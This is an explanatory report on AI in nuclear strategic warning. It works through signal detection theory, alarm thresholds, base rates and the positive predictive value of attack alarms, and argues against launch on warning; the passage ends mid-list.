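# Base rates and false alarms in AI-driven strategic threat warning

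## How strategic warning works and where AI enters it

A strategic warning system is the set of sensors, software, analysts and procedures a country uses to warn its leaders that a major attack, especially a nuclear one, is under way or in preparation. North America's first was the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations that the United States and Canada built around the Arctic Circle in the 1950s to detect Soviet bombers. Cortino and Murphy (2026) report in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that by 1957 the Soviet Union had a missile that could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, and that the Arctic radars could not detect it. The US Air Force responded, they write, with radars that detect ballistic missiles, completed in 1961, and in the 1970s with satellites that detect the heat of a launch. Satellites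 and radars remain the core of the system.

Computers have been used in strategic warning since at least the late 1950s, when SAGE, one of the first computer networks, passed early-warning data to the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The newer tools are machine learning, in which software learns from past examples how to sort signals, and language models, which can summarise reports and draft assessments.

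The American system is the best documented, partly because the Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted 2011 instruction on missile warning from US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear forces. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Some of the equipment has probably changed since 2011, but Hayes thinks the basic design remains the same.

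### From the sensor to the leader

A ballistic missile burns hot during the boost phase, the first few minutes of its flight. Infrared satellites, most of them in high orbits that keep them over the same part of the Earth, detect that heat within minutes of liftoff. They also pick up background noise. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference, and Hayes adds the afterburners of jet aircraft. The satellites send their data to a control station at Buckley in Colorado, where crews and software combine the readings into an event report.

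The instruction divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means recognising an event, such as a missile launch, against the noise. Discrimination means using features like direction and location to work out whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Many real launches do not, including missile tests, satellite launches and strikes between other countries in regional wars. Notification means passing the result to the command centres.

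Ground-based radars provide a second observation by tracking a missile in mid-course, after its engines have stopped. The main ones are in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. In the attack timeline from Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, this step comes 10 to 15 minutes after launch, when computers also update their predictions of where the warheads will land. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, software raises an alert automatically when the data pass preset thresholds, but American practice requires agreement between independent sensors that use different physical principles, a rule called dual phenomenology.

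People then do more of the work. American and Canadian staff work around the clock at the Missile Warning Center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Missile Warning Center Fact Sheet* (2022). The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, judges whether North America is under attack, and NORAD shares that judgement by conference call. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) describes the routine at the time. After a launch, the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference with the other command posts, while NORAD's director on duty contacted the sensor sites and quickly told everyone on the line whether the missile threatened North America.

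Most routine conferences went no further. If doubt remained, officers convened a second conference to evaluate the threat, and the level above that was a Threat Assessment Conference. According to figures Hayes reproduces from a 1985 thesis, routine conferences more than doubled between the late 1970s and the tense early 1980s, and evaluation conferences rose fourfold, but only six events reached the level of threat assessment. One event that reached it began on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*.

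The President is at the top of the chain. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) describes a conference in which the President and senior advisers receive the information they need to assess the attack and choose a response, after which the system must carry an authenticated order to the forces. According to Global Zero, NORAD's commander may brief the threat, but Strategic Command always briefs the options for striking back. Those options include launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles on evidence of an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. Much of a thirty-minute missile flight may be over by the time the President hears the options.

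### Two tasks that share a name

Everything so far concerns an attack already under way, where the evidence is physical and there are only minutes to assess it. A second task is to judge whether someone is preparing an attack. Analysts may have days or months to do this, and their evidence comes from intelligence, such as reports of bombers moving to new bases or submarines leaving port in unusual numbers, intercepted messages, and changes in leaders' public statements.

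Nuclear strategists usually reserve "strategic warning" for the slower task and call the faster one "tactical warning". The 2011 instruction, however, defines strategic warning as notice that hostilities may be imminent, received "minutes, hours, days, or longer" beforehand, and Hayes objects that this conflates two different ideas. A warning system in the broad sense has to do both jobs, but what software can contribute depends heavily on which job it is doing.

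Detecting a missile launch is a fairly well-defined problem for machine learning. A missile has either been launched or not, the answer is clear within half an hour, and tests and regional wars provide many real examples to learn from. Detecting preparation for a nuclear attack is not well defined, and there are almost no comparable examples. The enemy may not have decided whether to attack, or may call the attack off because the other side noticed and reacted. If the attack is called off, a correct warning will permanently look like a mistaken one. Software's success at recognising rocket plumes is therefore little evidence that a language model can judge whether an adversary is getting ready for war.

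### Four outcomes and the base rate

At any given time, a warning system can produce one of four outcomes. An alarm during an attack is a hit, and silence during an attack is a miss. When there is no attack, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct silence, which is by far the most common outcome and the only one that nobody records.

An operator who demands stronger evidence before sounding the alarm will have fewer false alarms but more misses. The American system makes this trade-off differently for different users of the same satellites. Troops within range of short-range missiles have very little time to take cover, so their commanders have adopted what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which means they want reports fast and accept that more of them will be false. For warning of nuclear attack on the homeland, the instruction allows "little room for error". It also concedes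 that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", which is hard to reconcile with its repeated demand for "unambiguous" information. Hayes calls reliance on that demand misleading, "if not delusional".

How many alarms are false also depends on the base rate, a factor outside the system. The base rate is how common the event is before anyone considers the alarm's evidence. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm never misses a fire and only occasionally reacts to cooking. Most households cook every day and never have a serious fire, so nearly every time the alarm sounds, the cause will be cooking. This happens because fires are so much rarer than meals, even though the alarm is a good one. The family quickly learns to open a window when it sounds instead of calling the fire brigade.

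Warning of nuclear attack is an extreme case of the base-rate problem. No country has ever fired a nuclear-armed missile at another, but sensors constantly record things that resemble missiles. The people who receive the alarm also cannot check it in person, as a family can check the stove when a smoke alarm goes off.

### What AI does at each stage

AI first enters strategic warning near the sensor, where there are the most signals. US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). These are false tracks, strings of sensor readings that resemble a missile in flight. Operators dismiss them long before anyone tells a leader that the country is under attack, so they differ from mistaken warnings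 of attack. Together the two figures imply about five real events a month, but Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a single quiet shift at Buckley, so the two counts presumably use different definitions.

The defence company Northrop Grumman spent 2023 and 2024 developing software to filter these tracks. The software assesses dozens of features, such as speed, altitude and motion, and classifies each track as real or false. Sodders reports that in a trial on more than 100,000 recorded tracks, the method could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real event. At the quoted ratio, that would still leave about 240 false tracks for each real one.

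Accounts differ on what "remove" means. Sodders describes a reduction in the false events that operators see. John Stengel, a Northrop executive, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET that the system would flag a doubtful track and still present it to the operator, who would make the decision. Hiding a track saves the operator's attention but could cause a miss that no human had a chance to catch, while labelling it keeps the human check and much of the workload. Stengel also said that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gave 2025 as the year for operational use. There is no public confirmation that the software entered service, and in November 2026 Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, still qualified its benefits with "if successful".

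The Space Force has certainly put newer conventional processing into service. FORGE, its replacement ground system for missile-warning satellites, centrally processes data from old and new satellites. A squadron at Buckley, which deals with regional events and technical intelligence, accepted the data-processing software on 23 September 2025. In its announcement, Space Operations Command cited speed, accuracy and more automation but did not mention AI. According to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, the squadron responsible for the round-the-clock warning mission should have FORGE by early 2027, and the system will later take in radar data as well. A system that combines satellite and radar data would be an obvious place to use machine learning.

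In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited bids for a system of this kind, called the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software should merge live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It should then issue "confidence-scored alerts", each with a rating of the software's confidence in it. It must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The alerts should be usable whether an analyst handles each one, a person only supervises, or the process is fully automated.

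The request is aimed at missile defence in general, where seconds matter because someone has to assign scarce interceptors. For warning of an intercontinental attack, the time saved would be small compared with the 10 to 15 minutes that pass before radar confirmation. Accuracy matters more there, but all Peck reports about it is that bidders should show "significant" improvement over existing systems. A confidence score is useful to a commander if alerts marked 90% prove true about nine times in ten. Showing that scores are this reliable for attacks that have never happened is much harder than cutting a delay to five seconds.

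Most other uses are still proposals. Agahi notes that present systems are semi-automated and depend on human operators to interpret incoming data. The proposals she collects include software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and software that spots odd readings from a failing sensor. The second would be valuable because many past false warnings began with technical faults. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command systems. Their best evidence is a 2025 statement by General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, that AI is "central" to modernising those systems, with humans keeping the final say over nuclear use. Their weaker evidence is that American nuclear laboratories have agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which shows interest in the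 models but not whether warning centres use them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's statement unless "directly" is read narrowly. But he considered indirect entry "all but certain", and expected it to come through the slower of the two warning tasks. US government agencies were already trying out chatbots. An analyst who uses one to summarise reports may pass its errors into an assessment and then a briefing, and the leader being briefed may never learn that AI was involved. Shanahan judged the language models of September 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions, and wanted analysts to disclose any use of them. Models have improved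 since, which weakens his objection to using them more than his case for disclosure.

The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), writing in June in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, found that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Theirs is the most recent overall judgement. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Warning of a coming attack begins with intelligence analysis, so AI can affect that warning even if nobody decides to install it in a nuclear system.

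Each of these tools changes which signals reach a person or how convincing those signals look. Whether that makes a mistaken war less likely depends on how often an attack alarm is real, what raises or lowers that chance, and what people do when they have little time to check whether it is real.

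## Accuracy and the alarm threshold

How often an attack alarm is real depends partly on two properties of the warning system. One is its accuracy, meaning how well its evidence separates attacks from everything else. The other is its threshold, the strength of evidence at which it sounds the alarm. People easily confuse the two, because a drop in false alarms can come from better accuracy or from a higher threshold. Raising the threshold also makes the system miss more attacks.

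Signal detection theory separates accuracy from the alarm threshold. Its best-known graph dates from the Second World War, when it was used to assess how well radar distinguished enemy planes from random interference (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, *Better Decisions through Science*, 2000). Green and Swets presented the theory to psychologists in a 1966 textbook, and it has since spread to medicine and other fields that depend on yes-or-no diagnoses.

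### Two overlapping curves

Suppose the system combines all its sensor data about an event into a single score, which is higher the more the event looks like an attack. Harmless events vary, so their scores form a bell curve around a low value. Attacks also vary, and their scores form a second bell curve around a higher value. Where the curves overlap, a score could have come from either kind of event.

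*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with pressure in the eye, a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified figures, healthy eyes measure between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes between 10 and 50. Any reading from 10 to 40 is therefore ambiguous, however carefully it is taken.

If the two curves have the same width, a single number, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the evidence separates them. It is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations (the usual measure of a curve's width). At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the score can't distinguish attacks from harmless events, and at d' = 1 they still overlap heavily. At d' = 4 they barely overlap, and a threshold halfway between the peaks would misclassify only about 2% of attacks and 2% of harmless events.

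Machine learning can reduce the overlap between the curves by finding a better way to compute the score, but someone still has to choose a threshold. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, makes this point about the algorithms that help decide which air passengers get extra screening. The scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is, so someone has to decide where to set the threshold.

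### What moving the threshold does

The threshold is a vertical line on the graph. The share of the attack curve to its right is the hit rate, and the share of the harmless curve to its right is the false-alarm rate, here always per case examined. Moving the line left raises both rates and moving it right lowers both, so reducing misses increases false alarms, and vice versa. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast X-rays, in which a stricter threshold might catch 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women, while a more lenient one might catch 95 and wrongly flag 50.

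The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the graph from the radar days, shows the available trade-offs by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the system never sounds the alarm, to the top right, where it always does. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, while greater accuracy raises the curve itself.

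The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen real attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless event. It is 0.5 for a system that guesses and 1 for a perfect system. For a system with d' = 4 it would be 0.998, far higher than for most human diagnosis.

Swets and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how greater accuracy can reduce errors. General radiologists first read a set of breast X-rays in their usual way. Months later they read the same images with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a fixed false-alarm rate of 20%, they would now find 80 of 100 cancers instead of 67. Alternatively, they could still find 67 and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. They could also reduce both errors by smaller amounts,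 which they could not have done by changing the threshold alone.

A claim about false alarms alone is weak evidence of accuracy. Northrop Grumman's claim that its missile-track filter removed 80% of false tracks is impressive only because of the accompanying claim that the filter discarded no real events.

### Finding the best threshold

Any alarm threshold produces some mix of false alarms and missed attacks. The best threshold depends on how common attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does.

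Let p be the base rate, here the chance that any given case is an attack. Let L be the likelihood ratio, how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is happening than if it is not. On the graph, L is the height of the attack curve at a given score divided by the height of the harmless curve. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, the odds of an attack after seeing the evidence are

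[p / (1 − p)] × L.

Staying silent risks a miss, and its expected cost is the probability of an attack times the cost of a miss. Sounding the alarm has an expected cost equal to the probability of no attack times the cost of a false alarm. The alarm is the better choice when silence has the higher expected cost, which happens when the odds of an attack exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. Putting the two steps together, the system should sound the alarm when

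L > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this rule in 1954. In the version Swets and colleagues print, each cost also includes the benefit the right decision would have brought. The "cost of a miss" is therefore how much worse off a country is when attacked without an alarm than when attacked with one, which is less than the harm of being attacked.

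The first bracket is the odds against an attack. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), writing about how scientists should weigh the consequences of error, conclude from the theory that nobody can set a threshold sensibly without base-rate information. In most fields the odds are moderate. Swets and colleagues report that thresholds in practice mostly fall between likelihood ratios of about 1/5 and 5, but the threshold for attack warning is far outside that range.

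### A worked example

Suppose the two curves have equal width and d' = 4, and one case in a million is a real attack. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the alarm should sound only when the evidence is at least about a million times more probable under attack than under no attack.

The score x is measured in standard deviations from the peak of the harmless curve. For equal-width bell curves, L = exp(d'x − d'²/2), so L reaches a million at x = (13.8 + 8) / 4, or about 5.45. The attack curve peaks at 4, so the best threshold is well above the typical attack's score. Only about 7% of attacks reach it, even though the system is almost perfect by ordinary standards.

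Making a miss worse lowers the threshold:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold (likelihood ratio) | Attacks caught | Harmless cases that trigger an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 10 million | 2% | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| Equal | 1 million | 7% | 1 in 41 million |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 61% | 1 in 10,300 |
| 1 million times | 1 | 98% | 1 in 44 |

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system catches about 61% of attacks, but only about 0.6% of its alarms are real. If the two errors are equally bad, about three in four alarms are real. Each threshold is optimal for the assumed severity of a miss, so a high proportion of false alarms does not prove that someone set the threshold badly.

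Better sensors or software would help. If d' rose from 4 to 5 and a miss were still 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the share of attacks caught would rise to 87% and the false-alarm rate would fall by roughly half, but fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

The base rate of one in a million is illustrative and probably too high. If each of the roughly 6,500 potential missile events that the US Space Force tracks every month counted as a case, that rate would mean a nuclear attack about every thirteen years. Nobody can measure the true rate. The paper *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that the evidence behind such probabilities may be so thin that the figures are "fuzzy". The best threshold is sensitive to the base rate. If false alarms and missed attacks are weighted equally, a base rate ten times higher would raise the share of attacks caught at the best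 threshold from 7% to 19%.

The equal-width curves are also a simplification. In a survey of accuracy measures, Swets noted that d' implies one fixed shape of ROC curve, but the curves researchers measure vary in shape. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used the same simple model for lie detectors. It warns against taking the numbers literally but says their orders of magnitude should hold under any credible alternative model.

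That reassurance is weaker here because the example depends on the extreme tail of the harmless curve, where real equipment does not follow a bell shape. Suppose that in one harmless case in 100,000, a fault produces evidence exactly like that of an attack. The likelihood ratio can then never exceed 100,000, however good the sensors are. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad and the base rate is one in a million, the best policy is never to sound the alarm on that evidence. For very rare events, the rate of convincing faults may matter more than d'.

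### Is a miss too terrible to risk?

*Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) describes the dispute over launch on warning as a tension between two risks, deliberate nuclear use and inadvertent use. The argument for a low threshold despite these calculations gives nearly all the weight to the first. Its premise is that failing to notice a nuclear attack would be the worst mistake a government could make, whereas a false alarm causes an anxious half hour.

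Its arithmetic is valid. If a miss is millions of times worse than a false alarm, the formula gives a very low threshold. In the worked example, catching 99% of attacks makes sense if a miss is about 3.7 million times as bad as a false alarm, and the system would then sound the alarm in about one harmless case in 21. Swets and colleagues describe a similar problem in aviation. Missing a crack in an aircraft wing may kill everyone on board, while a false alarm only takes a plane out of service. Even so, cracks are so rare that, in their account, a lenient threshold would produce an "unworkable" number of false positives. The argument for nuclear warning needs an even more lopsided ratio of harms, and it relies on two doubtful premises to get one.

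Missing an attack does less harm than the attack itself, because an alarm does not stop the missiles. Without a warning, a country loses the chance to act early, for example by moving its leaders, getting its bombers into the air or firing land-based missiles before they are hit. It can still retaliate if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike, for instance on submarines at sea. A paper from Brookings (2019), a Washington research institute, defines mutually assured destruction as a state in which neither side can avoid unacceptable damage, whoever strikes first. For countries in that position, a few minutes' warning has some value, but much less than the country itself.

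One serious objection is that governments do not always accept that they are in that position. According to the Brookings paper, the United States has resisted acknowledging it with China and has sought ways to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. A government that believes speed could save many of its people will consider a missed attack worse. A second objection is that a high threshold may raise the base rate itself, because an enemy who expects to go undetected may be more tempted to attack. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* criticizes a "lasting disdain for the surprise first strike" in American nuclear planning. However, its remedies include more research on attack warning and stricter adherence to the rules for buying equipment, which would improve accuracy and would not require a lower threshold. An enemy also gains less from a surprise attack when the target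 country's forces are more likely to survive it.

The second premise, that a false alarm does little harm, is true only if nobody takes an irreversible action in response. If the response is to launch, a false alarm starts the nuclear war that the system exists to prevent. For a country whose forces could survive an attack, that makes a false alarm worse than a miss. This case would belong in the top row of the table or above it, where the best threshold catches at most 2% of attacks. At that level of accuracy, warning from a single source would almost never justify a launch.

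Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply the same likelihood-ratio test to attacks on NATO and reach a similar conclusion. They measure harm in combat deaths, using the record of wars since 1816, and assume that the sensors never miss an attack. They find that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation might be of any size. They make an exception for an attack of known, limited scale, such as ten missiles that could each kill at most a million people. Their base rate is an 8.8% chance per year that NATO is attacked in a war of any kind, which they weight by how deadly past wars were. The chance that a particular sensor reading is a nuclear attack is surely far lower, and a lower base rate would strengthen their general conclusion and weaken the exception.

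*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms and assumed that the superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. It estimated about a 50% chance that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack. The equipment has changed since, so the estimate is a poor guide to today's risk. But it shows how quickly a small chance per event adds up when the system has to judge many events and the response to a mistake is to fire.

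### Who worries about misses

A country that doubts its weapons would survive a first strike has more reason to fear a miss, and China has long had such doubts. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) describes a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on military AI and autonomy. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that the review found the Chinese writers were mainly concerned with solving the problem of misses, in contrast with American military analysts.

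In Gady's (2018) interview, *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman explained this fear as the worry that China could not anticipate an incoming attack and respond quickly enough. She linked it to China's uncertainty about its own survivability. She added that Chinese planners recognise the danger of a false alarm, especially one that an outsider triggers by feeding false information into their systems.

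The review is weak evidence about where China sets its nuclear threshold. Its sources range from an academy for armoured forces to a laboratory for special optical fibres, so many of the writings probably have little to do with nuclear warning. Engineers who write about missed targets may also just be working on the problem their employer gave them.

Richter and Tom also cite later studies from China's Air Force Early Warning Academy, published in 2019 and 2020, on what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. A 2021 paper by three other researchers proposed combining several scans to reduce false alarms. Yet the 2020 edition of a leading Chinese military textbook stresses rapid response and barely mentions false alarms. Richter and Tom tentatively conclude that China would rather reduce false alarms through technology than through safeguards that slow its reaction.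 In signal detection theory, that means trying to raise accuracy without requiring more evidence before a response. This is a reasonable aim, but the worked example suggests that it would require very high accuracy.

### A threshold for looking and a threshold for acting

Part of the dispute over low thresholds comes from treating the alarm as a single decision. Swets and colleagues point out that when possible responses range from mild to drastic, a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds, each based on the relative harm of a false alarm and a miss at that level. The National Research Council noted that agencies using lie detectors can send a fair number of employees for further investigation but ultimately judge almost none of them deceptive.

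The mildest response to a possible missile is to look again. If missing an attack at this stage is a million times as bad as an unnecessary check, the bottom row of the table applies, and the system flags 98% of attacks and one in 44 harmless events. At 6,500 events a month, that would mean about 150 checks, which a staffed warning centre could manage. The horror of a missed attack is therefore a sound argument for a low alarm threshold at this stage. The American practice of opening routine conferences, most of which go no further, fits this argument well.

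Warnings to troops about short-range missiles follow similar logic. Under the 2011 missile-warning instruction, as Hayes quotes it, failing to report a missile that meets the criteria is a "mission failure", while a false report is to be cancelled at once. The same units normally require an operator to take two separate actions before releasing a report, to prevent accidental release. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The formula partly supports easing the rule, since a real attack is more likely in a crisis. But a false report is also more dangerous then if it reaches people deciding about nuclear weapons.

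Sending bombers into the air is a more serious step, but still a reversible one. Standley and colleagues use it as their main example because the aircraft can turn back after a false alarm. However, they note that an enemy seeing the bombers take off may itself have to decide whether to launch on warning.

Launching missiles needs the highest threshold because nobody can recall them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the American option to launch under attack depends on sensor data that indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". If medium confidence means roughly even odds, then at a base rate of one in a million the evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about a million. If it means that the sensors are working and the reading looks like a missile, the real probability of an attack could be tiny. A confidence score from an AI system would be ambiguous in the same way.

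Another option is to wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, considers an analyst who has seen some signals of a coming attack and must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait to learn more. Waiting is more realistic for that analyst than for a crew tracking a missile in flight.

With separate thresholds, an attack that falls below the first never gets a second look, so the first threshold caps the share of attacks the system can catch. The second look reduces false alarms only if it brings new evidence. If the staff only re-examine data from the same faulty sensor, the same fault can mislead them again.

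## Base rates and what an alarm is worth

A leader who hears an alarm needs to know the probability that it is real, which is called the positive predictive value. This depends partly on the system's accuracy and threshold, but when the event is rare it depends mostly on the base rate. For example, the National Research Council calculated that if 81% of a lie detector's flags are correct among criminal suspects, only 0.4% would be correct in a staff screening.

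### From Bayes' theorem to the value of an alarm

Let p be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, all per case examined. The chance that a case is an attack and sets off the alarm is p × h. The chance that it is harmless and sets off the alarm is (1 − p) × f. Once the alarm has sounded, there are no other possibilities, so Bayes' theorem gives

positive predictive value = (p × h) / [p × h + (1 − p) × f].

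The medical paper *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* derives the same formula for disease screening, where doctors call h the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f its specificity.

Suppose one case in a million is an attack, the system catches 99% of attacks, and it wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000. Among 100 million cases, there will be 100 attacks, and the system will flag 99 of them. It will also flag about 100,000 harmless cases, so only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real, even though the system catches 99% of attacks.

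The hit rate is the probability of an alarm given an attack, and the positive predictive value is the probability of an attack given an alarm. In this example they differ by a factor of 1,000. A leader who hears "the system is 99% accurate" and concludes that the alarm is 99% likely to be real has confused the two.

### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists have known about this mistake since at least 1955, when Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* discussed the tests that clinics used to classify patients. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the two probabilities as equal. They also complained that articles about new tests almost never reported base rates.

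Meehl and Rosen wanted a test to produce more correct decisions than someone could make from the base rate alone. No nuclear warning system could meet that standard. A person who said "no attack" every day since the first Arctic radars went up would have been right every time, while the real systems have raised false alarms. The standard counts all errors equally, which makes little sense when one error could kill millions of people.

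*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses "neglect" to mean ignoring the base rate or giving it far too little weight. It describes a question that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false-positive rate of 5%. How likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? If the test catches every real case, the answer is about 2%, because each true positive comes with about 50 false ones. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. Almost half said 95%, apparently because they took "5% of healthy people test positive" to mean "5% of people who test positive are healthy". Later studies found similar confusion. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites one in which doctors given the figures as conditional probabilities answered correctly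 only 10% of the time.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, a study funded by the US Defense Department, Bar-Hillel (1977) looked for the cause of the fallacy. Her best-known example concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab was green. Out of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 green and wrongly call 17 blue ones green, so the chance that the cab was green is 12 in 29, or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, and it remained so when she and other researchers changed the numbers, the order of the facts and the wording.

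She argues that people leave out the base rate because it seems irrelevant once they have evidence about the particular case. When she made the base rate look like a fact about the case, more people used it. In one version, two motors ran a pumping station, and one of them had caused 85% of past breakdowns. A test as accurate as the witness identified the other motor as the cause. The median estimate of the chance that the test was right was 40%, which is almost exactly correct, though in four similar stories the medians ranged from 38% to 75%.

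Bar-Hillel's subjects, most of them university applicants, solved short written puzzles, while warning officers are trained and see many false signals. But her explanation suggests that officers might still treat the rarity of nuclear attacks as background and a bright streak on an infrared sensor as evidence about this morning. They may find it easier to take into account that the satellite has reported two missiles this year that did not exist.

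### What counts as a case

The base rate and the false-alarm rate in the formula must refer to the same kind of case, but a warning system has no natural unit for counting cases. Suppose a system produces one serious false alarm a year. If each day is a case, the false-alarm rate is 1 in 365. If each of the about 78,000 potential missile events that the US Space Force tracks in a year is a case, the rate is 1 in 78,000. A manufacturer could therefore advertise a specificity of 99.999% instead of 99.7% by changing only the definition of a case.

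Either choice works, because the base rate shrinks in the same proportion and the value of an alarm stays the same. Mixing units, however, can produce large errors. Suppose a country expects one attack per 1,000 years. Combining that yearly figure in the formula with a false-alarm rate per event would suggest that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, when the correct figure is about 0.1%.

It is safer to count over time. In a long enough period, the number of real alarms is the number of attacks multiplied by the hit rate, and the length of the period cancels out:

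odds that an alarm is real = (attacks per year × hit rate) / false alarms per year.

If one attack is expected per 1,000 years, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises one serious false alarm a year, it would produce about one real alarm and 1,000 false ones over 1,000 years. About one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Raising the hit rate to 100% would hardly change this, while cutting false alarms by 90% would make about one alarm in 100 real. The system would have to produce fewer than about one serious false alarm per 1,000 years for an alarm to be more likely real than false.

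The result also depends on what counts as an alarm. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Marsh points out that Sennott and Crissey, in an earlier model, counted every conference that officers called to evaluate a possible threat. Marsh used a definition closer to NORAD's own and counted six false alarms from 1978 to 1980. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) lists between 43 and 255 such conferences a year from 1977 to 1983, but no more than two threat assessment conferences in any year.

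If an attack is a once-in-1,000-years event, about one alarm in 2,000 is real when there are two alarms a year, and about one in 260,000 when there are 255. The higher alarm rate is relevant to an officer joining a routine conference, but a president should consider the rate of alarms that reach the president.

### The same alarm in a crisis

Now suppose the two countries are in a crisis and the chance of an attack is 1% per week, about 500 times the rate in the previous example. If the system still produces one serious false alarm every 52 weeks, the odds that an alarm is real are (0.01 × 0.99) / (1/52), or about 0.51. About 34% of alarms would then be real, even though the equipment and the evidence are the same as in the previous example, where an alarm was almost certainly false.

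A crisis may also cause more false alarms. If it multiplies them by ten, the odds that an alarm is real fall to about 0.05, a probability of about 5%.

There are reasons to expect some increase. In their model of war between the United States and Russia, Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries normally apply dual phenomenology but accept a single kind of sensor in a crisis, and that a report officers would normally dismiss could be treated as an attack if nobody explained it in time. The model is based on public sources from the 1980s and 1990s, so these are assumptions about behaviour, not observations. Still, a modest change in behaviour would be enough for a tenfold increase. If officers held 100 evaluation conferences a year and a crisis led them to treat one in ten as serious, the rate would rise from one a year to about eleven.

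Under the rule for choosing a threshold, an irreversible response in calm times, when one alarm in 1,000 is real, makes sense only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. In the crisis, a miss has to be about twice as bad if there are no extra false alarms, and about 19 times as bad if there are ten times as many false alarms.

### The argument against launching on warning

An article in War on the Rocks criticises Nuño, Standley and the US government's Nuclear Posture Review for discussing surprise attack without asking how likely one is, or how that risk compares with the risk of a mistaken launch. It thinks a significant risk of surprise attack is improbable. The base-rate argument against launch on warning makes this comparison explicit:

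1. Real attacks are much rarer than serious false alarms.
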